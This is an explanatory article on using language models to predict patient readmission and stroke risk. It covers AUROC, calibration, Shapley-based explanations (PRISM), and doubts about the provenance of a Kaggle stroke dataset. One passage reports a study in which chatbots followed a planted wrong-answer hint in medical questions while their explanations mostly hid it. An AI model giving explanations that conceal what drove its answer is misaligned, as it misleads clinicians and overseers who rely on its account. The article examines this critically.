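# Transparency and trust in clinical risk prediction by language models from doctors' notes and tabular patient records

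## How a language model turns a patient record into a risk estimate

Clinical risk prediction uses a hospital's existing information about a patient to estimate the probability that a specific event will happen to them within a set time. Hospitals have long done this with points scores and statistical formulas. More recently, researchers have turned to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text and can take a doctor's note or a table of measurements as input and give a probability, such as 35%, as output. Clinicians who have to act on this estimate usually want to know where it came from, and several methods now provide an explanation with it. How much to trust the explanation depends first on how the model produced the estimate.

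### Two predictions and two kinds of record

One common target is 30-day readmission, a return to hospital as an inpatient within 30 days of discharge. CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare (public health insurance for older people), tracks unplanned readmissions after six conditions and procedures, including heart failure and pneumonia, through its *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*. AHRQ, the federal agency for healthcare research, counted 13.9 readmissions for any cause per 100 US hospital stays from 2016 to 2020.

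The other target is stroke, for which the time period needs more care. A 20% risk of stroke over ten years and a 20% risk over one year call for different treatment, but prompts sometimes leave the period out. *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction* (Nan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes an example prompt for estimating each person's probability of having a stroke, without a time period. Anyone checking such an estimate against what later happens must first decide how long to wait.

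Mrs Doyle, an invented patient, is 79, has heart failure, high blood pressure and diabetes, and is going home after six days in hospital. Her tabular record holds values in named fields: age 79, systolic blood pressure 152, two admissions in the past year, and a list of diagnosis codes. Her discharge summary is written in prose, and in it her doctor notes that she lives alone, twice mixed up her tablets on the ward, and turned down a visiting nurse.

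The table has no obvious field for anything in that last sentence. Craig, Arias and Gillman (2017), in *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes*, point out that a table can miss even a diagnosis as basic as diabetes or dementia if nobody treated it during that stay. They add that notes often cover the patient's history, whether a treatment worked, and occasionally the doctor's opinion of the outlook. But at the Florida hospital they studied, doctors wrote 40% of discharge notes after the patient had left, too late to change anything about the discharge.

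### Three ways to use the model

The simplest method is direct prompting, which means giving the model Mrs Doyle's data and asking for the probability. A note can be entered unchanged, but a table must first be converted to text, typically a list of field names and values followed by a question. The prompt in *REACT-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of clinical prediction tasks, lists diagnoses, drugs and laboratory results, followed by the question "Will the patient be readmitted to hospital within 30 days after discharge?" It then states that the model is not a medical professional but must answer anyway.

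The model may write out "35%", or software may read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. The two figures can differ. Written answers are also unstable. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, note that the same input can produce a different output on a second run. Nan and colleagues cite work in which models gave conflicting answers when asked whether an event would happen and whether it would not.

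A hospital with plenty of past records can instead train a language model to output a score. It collects old discharge summaries, marks which patients came back, and adjusts the model's internal weights until its scores fit those outcomes, a process called fine-tuning. NYUTron, a readmission model that researchers at New York University tested in a working hospital, was fine-tuned. Another method needs less computation because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged. It uses the model only to convert each note into a list of numbers, then trains a small classifier on those numbers.

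In the remaining arrangement, a separate prediction model produces the probability and the language model assists it. *Paging Dr. GPT* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score the discharge summaries of 14,011 heart patients from 1 to 100 on risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health. The three scores then went into a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. Anyone can inspect the regression's weights, but how GPT-4o-mini arrived at a score, such as 70 for readmission, is as opaque as its response to any other prompt.

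The language model can also be used only at the last step, to explain a risk estimate that it did not produce. Mesinovic and colleagues describe a proposal for a system that would adapt such explanations to each reader. The obvious danger for Mrs Doyle is that a fluent explanation could include a reason the formula never used.

### Ranking patients

Risk estimates can be good in two separate ways. One is discrimination. When a model scores a group of patients, such as Mrs Doyle and four others, discrimination is how well its estimates rank those who have the event above those who do not.

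| Patient | Estimate | Doubled estimate | Back within 30 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrs Doyle | 35% | 70% | Yes |
| Patient B | 30% | 60% | No |
| Patient C | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| Patient D | 15% | 30% | No |
| Patient E | 10% | 20% | No |

Two patients came back and three did not, so there are six ways to pair a patient who came back with one who did not. The model ranked Mrs Doyle above all three patients who did not come back, and Patient C above D and E but not B. It therefore ranked five of the six pairs correctly, which gives an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would score 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would score 1. For yes-or-no outcomes, the C-index, or c-statistic, is the same quantity.

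By this measure, language models have done better with notes than with tables. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark since extended to models from early 2025, tested them on MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one Boston teaching hospital. In predicting readmission from notes, OpenAI's o3-mini-high reached an AUROC of 0.876 with direct prompting alone. GatorTron, an older medical language model, reached 0.760 after fine-tuning and 0.708 with its weights frozen. But results varied widely among the newer models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.873 on readmission, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.582, not far above chance, even though it was the best model tested at predicting deaths from notes.

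The order was different for tabular records, where the best prompted model reached 0.739 for readmission, compared with 0.825 for a conventional neural network trained on the full dataset. Prompting did beat conventional models trained on only ten patients. Later models have not clearly closed the gap with fully trained networks. In *TRIAGE* (2026), which covers patient measurements taken at irregular intervals, GPT-5.1 without special training still ranked patients less accurately than specialised networks did.

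A model with a higher AUROC is not always better at identifying the patients at highest risk. Anderson and colleagues predicted readmission within 90 days and got AUROCs of 0.666 from the tabular record, 0.711 from GPT-4o-mini's three scores, and 0.720 from both together. Among the 2.5% of patients each model ranked at highest risk, however, 21% were readmitted for the table-only model and 17% for the combined one. Each group had only about 105 patients, so the difference is roughly four patients and could easily be due to chance. Still, a ward that could follow up only that many patients would have no evidence from these results that the language model helped.

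### Getting the probability right

In the doubled column, every estimate is twice as high but the order is the same, so the AUROC is still 0.83. If the hospital sends a nurse to the five patients' homes in order of risk until the money runs out, doubling the estimates doesn't change who gets a visit. If it sends a nurse to everyone at 30% or above, four people get a visit instead of two. Mrs Doyle is also told that she has a 70% chance of coming back, instead of 35%.

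Calibration is the agreement between estimated probabilities and the rates at which events occur. It can only be checked across a group of patients. If a model is well calibrated, about 35 of 100 patients with an estimate of 35% should return. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts patients into bands by their estimates and averages the gaps between each band's average estimate and its actual rate, weighted by the number of patients in each band. Suppose a model gives 80 patients an estimate of 30%, and 8 of them (10%) return. It gives another 20 patients an estimate of 60%, and 8 of them (40%) return. The model correctly gives the higher estimate to the group with four times the risk, but both estimates are 20 percentage points too high, so the calibration error is 0.20.

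Real models do worse than this. Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a model small enough to run on a laptop, which they had adapted to hospital notes but never trained on patients' outcomes. On tabular records from MIMIC-IV, its AUROC for 30-day readmission was 0.671, about level with a conventional model trained on local patients (0.684), and its calibration error was 0.27. For deaths in hospital, it ranked patients by risk very well, with an AUROC of 0.926, but its average estimate was 31.2%, twelve times the actual death rate of 2.6%.

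A model can link heart failure and confusion to worse outcomes without having information on how often patients at a particular hospital die or are readmitted. In Lee and colleagues' test data, the readmission rate was 20.5%, compared with AHRQ's national figure of 13.9%. To correct for local differences, the researchers fitted an adjustment with two parameters to local patients whose outcomes they knew. It cut the readmission error to 0.02, and 200 such patients were enough to bring the error to between 0.014 and 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks. The AUROC did not change because the adjustment does not reorder patients, so if the model wrongly ranks Mrs Doyle below a healthier patient, the adjustment will not fix that.

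According to *CURA* (2026), the vast majority of studies that use language models to predict risk from notes focus on discrimination and pay little attention to calibration. Models' raw answers also suggest that they don't produce fine-grained probabilities. When Anderson and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate patients' risk of death from 1 to 100, it gave one of eight round numbers for over 99% of them. Death rates rose with the score, so it worked for ranking patients, but a score of 70 should not be read as a 70% chance of dying.

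### Log-odds

Explanations that add up the effects of separate facts usually work in log-odds instead of percentages. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The calculation starts with the national readmission rate, 13.9%. The odds are 0.139 / 0.861 = 0.161, and their natural logarithm is −1.82. The adjustments for Mrs Doyle are made up for illustration. Her two earlier admissions add 0.7, her heart failure adds 0.4 and living alone adds 0.3, while her steady weight at discharge subtracts 0.2. The total is −1.82 + 1.2 = −0.62. Raising *e* to that power gives odds of 0.54, and dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives her estimated risk, 0.54 / 1.54 = 0.35, or 35%.

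Adding contributions as log-odds keeps the estimated probability between 0 and 1, whereas a sum of percentages could exceed 100%. However, a contribution in log-odds has no fixed size in percentage points. The same 1.2 that raises Mrs Doyle's risk from 14% to 35% would raise another patient's from 2.6% to about 8%, or from 50% to 77%. Lee and colleagues' correction also works on the log-odds scale. It multiplies every patient's log-odds by one fitted number and adds another, which shifts the estimates but keeps their order.

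### Explanations that fit the model and explanations that fit the reader

Mrs Doyle's list of additions and subtractions is an example of factor contributions, which divide the difference between a base rate and an estimate among pieces of patient information. Researchers usually calculate them with a method called Shapley values. A surrogate model is a simple equation that researchers fit to a complex model's inputs and outputs so that they can understand roughly how the complex model behaves. Stated reasons are what a language model writes when someone asks it to explain its answer.

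A model's explanation of its risk estimate can sound right without reflecting how the model reached that estimate. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. Suppose a model writes that Mrs Doyle's estimated risk is 35% because she has heart failure and lives alone. A cardiologist would probably find this reasonable. But if deleting both facts from her note leaves the estimate at 35%, while deleting the name of her ward lowers it to 20%, the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

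In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a hint to medical multiple-choice questions that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' explanations almost never did.

In the 1990s, a US research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could send the low-risk ones home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern in the data was real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule accurately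 described what the model had learned, and patients were protected from it because doctors could see that it was absurd. An explanation tuned to please its readers would have left the rule out. The project's neural networks were more accurate and had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could read them, so the team chose not to use them on patients.

Checking whether an explanation is faithful is harder than checking a ranking, because there is no record of what actually produced the model's estimate to compare it with. Researchers therefore use indirect tests, such as deleting a fact from the patient record and seeing how the estimate changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that these tests rely on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

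### What clinicians feel and what they do

Trust is a person's attitude that a system can be depended on. Reliance is what the person does with its advice in each case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) draws this distinction in much the same terms. For example, a nurse may say she doubts the 35% risk estimate but still book Mrs Doyle's home visit.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, measured both trust in AI advice and acceptance of it. They showed 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with an AI diagnosis and recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. Participants rated their trust in wrong advice about 0.8 points lower than in correct advice on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%), which is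 overreliance. The true figure may be slightly higher, since the researchers counted 50 missing responses as rejections. Most participants were nurses judging diagnoses on a screen, with no patient at stake, so the 50% is weak evidence of how often a hospital team would accept a bad readmission estimate. The study does show that asking people about their trust is no substitute for counting their decisions. Doctors' opinions of explanations are no substitute either. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an experiment on treating sepsis, how useful doctors said they found the explanations did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI's suggestions.

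## PRISM on stroke: building an estimate from factor contributions

The factor contributions that raised Mrs Doyle's readmission risk from 14% to 35% were made up. PRISM (Probability Reconstruction via Shapley Measures), which Nan and colleagues published in January 2026, is a method for getting real ones from a language model. It shows the model many pairs of records that differ in a single fact and uses the answers to work out how much each fact contributes to the risk. It then adds these contributions to a starting risk to get its estimate, rather than asking the model for the patient's overall risk. The list of contributions is therefore the calculation that produced the estimate.

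### Shapley values

How much a fact adds to a model's estimate depends on which facts the model has already been given. Suppose a model puts a woman's log-odds of stroke at −3.0 given no information about her, −2.0 given only that she is 82, −2.2 given only that she has high blood pressure, and −0.8 given both. If her age is entered first, it adds 1.0 and her blood pressure then adds 1.2. If the order is reversed, her blood pressure adds 0.8 and her age adds 1.4.

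Both orders are equally valid, so the Shapley value averages each factor's contributions across them, giving 1.2 for age and 1.0 for blood pressure. These add up to 2.2, the increase from −3.0 to −0.8. Lloyd Shapley devised this rule in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players.

With more factors, the average covers every possible order. For a patient with *m* factors, the Shapley value of factor *i* is

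φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

S is a background set, which is any selection of the factors other than *i*, and |S| is the number of factors in it. f(S) is the model's output in log-odds when given only those factors, and the sum runs over every S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before factor *i*.

The stroke records have ten factors, so each factor has 512 possible background sets. PRISM samples ten times per factor instead of trying every set. For each sample, it shuffles the ten factors and uses those that come before the factor in question as the background set. The average of the ten differences approximates the result of the full formula.

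### Paired prompts and the reference patient

PRISM measures each difference by putting two versions of the record in the same prompt, one with the factor and one without. Nan and colleagues accept that the model's probabilities may be wrong in absolute terms, but argue that it captures the relation between two similar cases well. They cite research in which language models were more reliable at ranking and comparing than at estimating probabilities. PRISM uses both the direction and the size of each difference, and that research supports the direction better than the size.

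If a missing factor's cell in the table is blank or reads "unknown", the model may raise its estimate just because information is absent. The tabular version of PRISM therefore fills in missing values with those of a reference patient. For stroke, this is a 40-year-old man who has never smoked or married, lives in the countryside, works in the private sector, and has no high blood pressure or heart disease. His average glucose is 90 and his body mass index (BMI) is 24.

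To find how much "age 82" contributes, PRISM might draw high blood pressure and smoking as the background set. One row of the prompt describes a 40-year-old smoker with high blood pressure who otherwise matches the reference patient. The next row changes only the age, to 82. The model receives ten such pairs per prompt, and has to analyse every person briefly and score their risk from 1 to 10.

Suppose the model scores these two people 4 and 7. Nan and colleagues do not state how they turn scores into probabilities. The simplest way would be to divide by ten, although a score of 10 would then need special treatment because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds. Dividing by ten gives log-odds of −0.41 and 0.85, a difference of 1.25. PRISM averages this difference with those from the other nine pairs.

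When it has a contribution for every factor, PRISM adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

estimate = σ(φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₘ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function, σ, is the same conversion that produced Mrs Doyle's 35%. The term φ₀ is the base rate in log-odds, which in this version should be the reference patient's risk.

### One patient and three base rates

Nan and colleagues present four worked cases from the stroke table but don't say which of their two models produced them. The first is an 82-year-old woman who had a stroke.

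| Factor | Patient | Reference patient | Contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | Yes | No | +1.64 |
| Age | 82 | 40 | +1.17 |
| Smoking | Smokes | Never smoked | +0.85 |
| Heart disease | Yes | No | +0.66 |
| Sex | Female | Male | −0.08 |
| Average glucose | 84 | 90 | 0 |
| BMI | 25.6 | 24 | 0 |
| Work | Government | Private sector | 0 |
| Marital status | Never married | Never married | 0 |
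| Residence | Rural | Rural | 0 |

The contributions sum to 4.24, which multiplies the odds of stroke by about 69. The worked case uses a base rate of 1%, or −4.60 in log-odds. Adding 4.24 gives −0.36, which the sigmoid function converts to a probability of 41%.

But an appendix to the same paper gives a different base rate, 0.1%. Nan and colleagues describe asking a model five times for the reference patient's risk and averaging the answers. The table below applies both figures to the same woman, along with the share of people in the whole dataset who had a stroke.

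| Base rate | Where it comes from | Log-odds | Estimate for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Model's average answer for the reference patient | −6.91 | 6.5% |
| 1% | Used in the worked case | −4.60 | 41% |
| 4.87% | Share of the dataset with a stroke | −2.97 | 78% |

Her contributions are the same in every row. The 78% is only an illustration, because its base rate of 4.87% is an average over everyone in the dataset, including old people with high blood pressure. The contributions measure differences from a healthy 40-year-old man, so combining them with that average counts some of the risk from age and illness twice. The other two base rates are both meant to describe the reference patient, but they give the woman an estimated risk of 6.5% or 41%, a difference large enough to change a treatment decision.

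Changing the base rate shifts every patient's log-odds (logit) equally, so it strongly affects calibration but not AUROC. Nan and colleagues report that PRISM's stroke estimates were better calibrated than those of the methods they compared it with, provided the user picks "a proper base logit". They suggest taking it from historical statistics or experts. That is sensible, but the accuracy of the percentage then depends heavily on the base rate, which the list of contributions does not help justify.

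### What a zero means

Five of the woman's ten factors have a contribution of zero. Two of them, her marital status and rural home, are the same as the reference patient's, so swapping them changes nothing and their contributions must be zero. The other three, her government job, glucose and BMI, differ from his, so a zero means that either the model's scores did not change or the increases and decreases cancelled out.

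A zero of the first kind is easy to misread. Another of the four cases is a 68-year-old man with heart disease but no high blood pressure. His list has 0.00 beside blood pressure because the reference patient doesn't have high blood pressure either. But high blood pressure added 1.64 and 1.41 in the two patients who had it, so its absence is probably one of the main reasons his estimate, 37%, is not higher. If the reference patient had high blood pressure, the man's list would probably have a large negative number in that row.

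### A puzzle about glucose

The 68-year-old man's average glucose of 224 adds 0.62 to his log-odds, while a glucose of 117 adds 0.98 for the fourth case, a 29-year-old woman. This seems backwards. If the figures are in mg/dL, the usual American unit, 224 is far above normal and 117 is only slightly above.

The patient's other factors may explain this, because a Shapley value depends on them. Slightly high glucose, for example, might mean more in a young woman with nothing else wrong than in an older man who already has heart disease. PRISM does pick up effects like this. In a test on loan defaults, Nan and colleagues found that an income above $120,000 lowered the log-odds of default by 0.65 on average when the loan was above $30,000, but only by 0.26 when it was below $10,000.

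Noise could also produce the gap. Each contribution is an average of only ten comparisons, and the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.0, at which answers vary from run to run. If the ten differences had a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, their average would have a standard error of 0.16, and the gap between two such averages would have a standard error of 0.22. The actual gap of 0.36 would then be 1.6 standard errors, which is too small to rule out chance.

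The 1-to-10 scale may matter most. If scores are divided by ten, moving from 1 to 2 adds 0.81 in log-odds, while moving from 5 to 6 adds 0.41. If glucose raised the young woman's score from 1 to 2 in seven pairs and from 1 to 3 in the other three, its contribution for her would be 0.97. If it raised the man's score from 5 to 6 in five pairs and from 5 to 7 in the other five, its contribution for him would be 0.63. These results are close to the printed values, even though in this example glucose raises the man's score by more points on average (1.5, against 1.3 for the woman).

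The remaining case makes it seem less likely that context is the whole explanation. A 52-year-old woman's glucose of 95 is normal and only five units above the reference patient's, yet it adds 0.51, enough to multiply her odds of stroke by 1.7. On a ten-point scale, the model can't express a tiny increase. It can only leave the score alone or raise it by a full point. If it raised a score of 1 to 2 in six pairs out of ten, that alone would add 0.49.

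A few extra runs would help distinguish between these explanations. Running the same patient repeatedly would measure the noise, asking for percentages instead of scores would remove the coarse steps, and putting a glucose of 224 into the young woman's record would test whether the rest of the record changes glucose's contribution. Nan and colleagues report none of these checks. Without them, a difference of a few tenths between two contributions is too small to interpret.

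### Two numbers from one model

For an ordinary prediction formula, Shapley values add up exactly to its output. Nan and colleagues prove that this still holds with a reference patient, as long as the model always gives the same number for the same input. A language model that writes out its answers does not meet that condition. PRISM also samples background sets, uses a different prompt from the one for direct answers, and may take its base rate from another source. Its rebuilt estimate can therefore differ from the one the same model gives when asked directly.

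The paper's clearest example is a football match. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, asked directly, gave Manchester City a 65% chance of beating Tottenham at home. With the same model, PRISM's contributions were 0.47 for squad quality, −0.41 for past meetings, 0.15 for recent form, −0.45 for injuries and 0 for external conditions. They sum to −0.24, which lowers the base rate of 50% to an estimate of 44%. City lost, though one match is very little evidence of which estimate was better.

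The list fully accounts for PRISM's 44%. It would be badly wrong as an explanation of the direct answer of 65%, because the contributions count against City overall and the direct answer favours them. A hospital would make this mistake if it used a model's direct answer as the risk estimate and attached PRISM's list to explain it. If it used PRISM's own estimate, the arithmetic would match, but the list would still not explain the couple of hundred smaller judgments behind that estimate, such as why the model scored one record 4 and another 7.

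### Overlapping factors

Suppose the 82-year-old woman's record had an eleventh field, showing that she takes blood pressure tablets, and the model treated the tablets and the diagnosis as the same information. Whichever came first in the order would add 1.64 and the other would add nothing, so each would average 0.82 over all orders. Her estimate would still be 41%, but the extra field alone would move high blood pressure from first place on the list to third, behind age and smoking.

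Nan and colleagues try to prevent this by removing duplicate fields, but that does not help with distinct factors that tend to occur together, such as age, high blood pressure and heart disease. If a prompt gives only an age of 82, the model may treat high blood pressure as likely, and age's contribution then includes some of the risk from high blood pressure. If the prompt fills in missing facts from the reference patient, it states that the patient does not have high blood pressure, and age's contribution no longer includes that risk. Both are reasonable ways to handle a missing fact, but they can produce different lists of contributions for the same patient.

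Filling gaps from a reference patient also creates patients who could not exist. One of the dataset's categories for type of work is "children". For a five-year-old, PRISM would ask the model to score a 40-year-old whose work is "children" and a five-year-old with a job in the private sector, and it is hard to say what the right scores would be. *IDEA*, by He, Jiang and colleagues, describes another factor-based method for language models, which samples factors while preserving the dependencies between them. This avoids most impossible patients, but a factor the model ignores can be credited with an effect because it usually accompanies one that the model uses.

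### Critics of Shapley explanations

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises a more basic objection than overlapping factors. It argues that Shapley values, which divide credit among factors as if they were players in a game, are a poor match for what people want from an explanation. It advises against using them except in narrow settings where the values have a clear meaning.

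*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a factor relevant to a prediction can have a Shapley value of zero, and that an irrelevant factor can have a non-zero value and so outrank it. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the outranking result to functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. Both papers call a factor relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of facts that is enough to fix the output.

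For example, a hospital's alert might go off for any patient who has atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) or has had a stroke before. If a patient has atrial fibrillation but no earlier stroke, the first condition is enough to set off the alert, so by this definition the absence of an earlier stroke is irrelevant. If each condition is present in half of patients, independently of the other, the alert goes off for 75% of them, and this patient's Shapley values are +0.375 for atrial fibrillation and −0.125 for "no earlier stroke".

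A defender of Shapley values can reply that the −0.125 is not a mistake. Someone who knew only that the patient had never had a stroke would be right to lower the chance of an alert from 75% to 50%. The Shapley value averages changes like that one, while the critics want to know which facts guarantee the result. Both are worth knowing, but the proofs show that one number cannot provide both. They do not show how often the two conflict in practice, which *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves partly to future work, and a language model scoring ten factors is very different from a short logical rule. Still, one version of the problem is routine in PRISM, where a factor that matches the reference patient gets zero however much the estimate depends on it.

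### Contributions are not causes

The 1.64 for high blood pressure measures how the model's scores differ between records that list the condition and records that do not. Taking it off the 82-year-old woman's total lowers her estimate from 41% to 12%, but her doctor cannot use that drop to predict how much treating her blood pressure would reduce her risk. A patient whose tablets work well still has the diagnosis in her record, and people with high blood pressure differ from people without it in many other ways that tablets do not change.

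In the pneumonia model, asthma would also have had a negative contribution, even though asthma does not protect patients from dying of pneumonia. A language model has presumably been trained on a good deal of text about what causes strokes, so some of its contributions may be close to real causal effects. But PRISM's method does not separate these from contributions that reflect only association. To learn how much treatment helps, a doctor needs evidence from trials or studies designed to measure causal effects.

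Nan and colleagues write that showing how each factor affects an estimate helps build trust in such systems, but they did not test this on clinicians. Their evidence on the explanations consists of worked cases, which they judged to agree with known patterns in medicine, finance and farming. This agreement makes the explanations plausible, but it does not establish whether a doctor would understand the zero beside "no high blood pressure" or would spot a wrong estimate more easily with the list than without it.

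### Ranking stroke patients

For the main test, Nan and colleagues drew 150 people who had had a stroke and 150 who had not from a public table of 5,110 people on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets. They ran PRISM and several other methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, both 2025 models that newer ones have since replaced. One of the other methods, BIRD, also works factor by factor, using a network of conditional probabilities.

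| Method | AUROC, GPT-4.1-mini | AUROC, Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 0.804 | 0.836 |
| Average of ten direct answers | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| BIRD | 0.778 | 0.803 |
| PRISM | 0.814 | 0.826 |

For stroke, PRISM scored about the same as direct prompting on GPT-4.1-mini and slightly lower on Gemini. The standard errors of its two scores are 0.031 and 0.025, so the gaps don't mean much. Nan and colleagues suggest that the models already know the subject well enough to answer directly. The reason to use PRISM for stroke therefore has to be its explanation. PRISM did better elsewhere, for example in predicting loan defaults, where it scored 0.654 with Gemini, compared with 0.536 for one direct answer.

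That explanation is slow to produce. Each patient takes ten prompts, one per factor, and each prompt holds twenty records, so the model scores 200 records per patient. With GPT-4.1-mini, this took 92.7 seconds per patient on average, or almost eight hours for 300 patients run one after another. A minute and a half would be tolerable for one patient in a clinic, but not for rescoring a whole hospital every morning. Averaging ten direct answers ranked patients equally well, and it also takes ten prompts, but much shorter ones.

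Half the people in the test had had a stroke, compared with about one in twenty in the full table. This difference doesn't affect AUROC, but it does affect measures based on precision, the share of flagged people who have had a stroke. For example, if a cut-off caught 80% of the people with strokes and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest, its precision would be 76% in the balanced sample but only 14% in the full table. The paper's precision-based scores, such as 0.783 for PRISM with GPT-4.1-mini, come from the balanced sample and would be much lower at the full table's stroke rate.

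The wording of the task is also inconsistent. The direct prompt asks how likely it is that the person "will have a stroke", while PRISM's prompt asks whether each person likely "has stroke". A copy of the dataset's description in *Stroke Data* defines the outcome as whether the patient "had a stroke", with no dates, so some measurements may have been recorded after the stroke. A doctor might have diagnosed high blood pressure because of the stroke, or the patient might have quit smoking after it. An AUROC of 0.81 on this table shows that a model can pick out people who have had strokes, which is easier than predicting future strokes. Including children makes the task easier still, because almost any method will rank a healthy six-year-old below an 80-year-old stroke patient.

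### Where the Kaggle table came from

Nobody has established who the 5,110 people are. The copied description in *Stroke Data* gives the origin as "Confidential Source" and restricts the table to educational use.

The smaller table could be an extract from the one that Nwosu and John (2019) used in *Predicting Stroke from Electronic Health Records*. Both have the same twelve fields, but matching columns do not prove that. The larger table covers 29,072 patients. The consulting firm McKinsey had released it for a programming contest, and it was also available on Kaggle. Researchers have given different origins for the data. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* (May 2026), two papers placed the data in Bangladeshi clinics, another credited clinical volunteers, and another named McKinsey.

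Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined a stroke table and a diabetes table from Kaggle. The stroke table has the same title and fields as the one PRISM used. The researchers checked both tables against nine reporting items on where data come from, and their university, QUT (2026), gives the score as zero out of nine. The team could not verify that either table was authentic and concluded that neither should inform research or practice. An earlier draft, quoted in Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026), described the tables as "likely to be simulated or fabricated", but the abstract of the published version omits those words.

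The evidence suggests but does not prove that the data were fabricated. Retraction Watch reports that the two datasets contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unusual for real hospital data. It does not break these findings down by table.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built clinical prediction models on either table, and three of those models showed signs of use in clinical practice. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reported that two public stroke calculators based on the data were still online. According to QUT, journals had retracted seven articles by July 2026. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026) reported that the stroke table was still available later that month. Kaggle had removed a different dataset, made up of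 photographs.

Nan and colleagues' paper came out a month before the first draft of this criticism, and they used the table to compare methods, not to build a tool for patients. Kaggle told Retraction Watch that synthetic datasets are legitimate for "benchmarking and development", which is roughly what they did. But if somebody generated the patients from common knowledge about stroke, making the old and hypertensive ones more likely to have had one, a language model that had learned the same common knowledge would rank them well. Its AUROC would then measure its agreement with the person who made the table, not how well it ranks real patients.

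### Whether the models had seen the table

A language model may also have been trained on a public dataset, in which case a test on that dataset partly measures memorisation. The stroke table has been on Kaggle since 2021, and there are copies elsewhere, including on DataHub's *Stroke Prediction Dataset* page. Nan and colleagues chose GPT-4.1, the larger relative of the model they used for stroke, for a test on apple prices because its training data ended in June 2024 and so could not include prices from 2025. They report no similar precaution for the stroke table, and no check on whether either model had been trained on it.

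The model was probably exposed to the dataset during training. Bordt and Nori (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested language models for knowledge of well-known tables and found that the models had seen many of them in training. For some tables, a model could reproduce important statistics but not the rows themselves. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) considers public datasets from sites such as Kaggle almost certain to be in the training data.

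It is difficult to prove that a model saw a particular table in training. The usual test is to ask the model to complete rows from memory, but *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (2025) reports that this can miss exposure. On Adult, a famous table of census incomes, all the models tested reproduced almost nothing, although other tests pointed to contamination. PRISM had one of its clearest gains over direct prompting on that table.

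Exposure to test data during training does not always raise scores. *Large Scale Transfer Learning for Tabular Data via Language Modeling* (2024) describes a model trained on millions of public tables. Its performance had no clear relationship to possible overlap between the test and training data, and it did somewhat better on the tables without suspected overlap. The model trained on rows in shuffled order and never on its full collection, so the finding may not apply to commercial chatbots.

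If GPT-4.1-mini or Gemini had memorized individual rows, direct prompting would probably benefit more than PRISM. A direct prompt contains the patient's complete record, which could match a memorized row. Most of PRISM's prompts mix the patient's values with the reference patient's, and those mixtures don't appear in any dataset. Memorization could therefore partly explain why PRISM did not beat direct prompting on stroke. Running both methods on hospital records that have never been public would test this.

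## PRISM on doctors' notes: explaining a readmission estimate

The stroke table already had its ten factors in separate fields. A discharge summary is continuous prose, so a language model must first choose the factors and write them before PRISM can compare them. PRISM then measures how much each factor the model wrote changes the estimate, not how much the doctor's own words do.

### From a note to a list of factors

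Nan and colleagues first ask a language model for the smallest set of non-overlapping aspects that covers all the information the prediction requires. For readmission there were eight, including the patient's overall health and recent hospital course. The model then writes a short summary of the note under each aspect, and each summary becomes one factor.

This version of PRISM has no reference patient and leaves a missing factor's summary out of the prompt. The paper's prompts for two other text tasks, forecasting apple prices and football results, show how the comparison works. The model first scores the case from 1 to 10 using only the background summaries. The same prompt then adds one more summary as new information, and the model must give a new score if that summary "directly influences the estimation" or repeat the original score if it does not. This wording makes it easy for the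 model to keep its original score, so some small effects may be recorded as zero.

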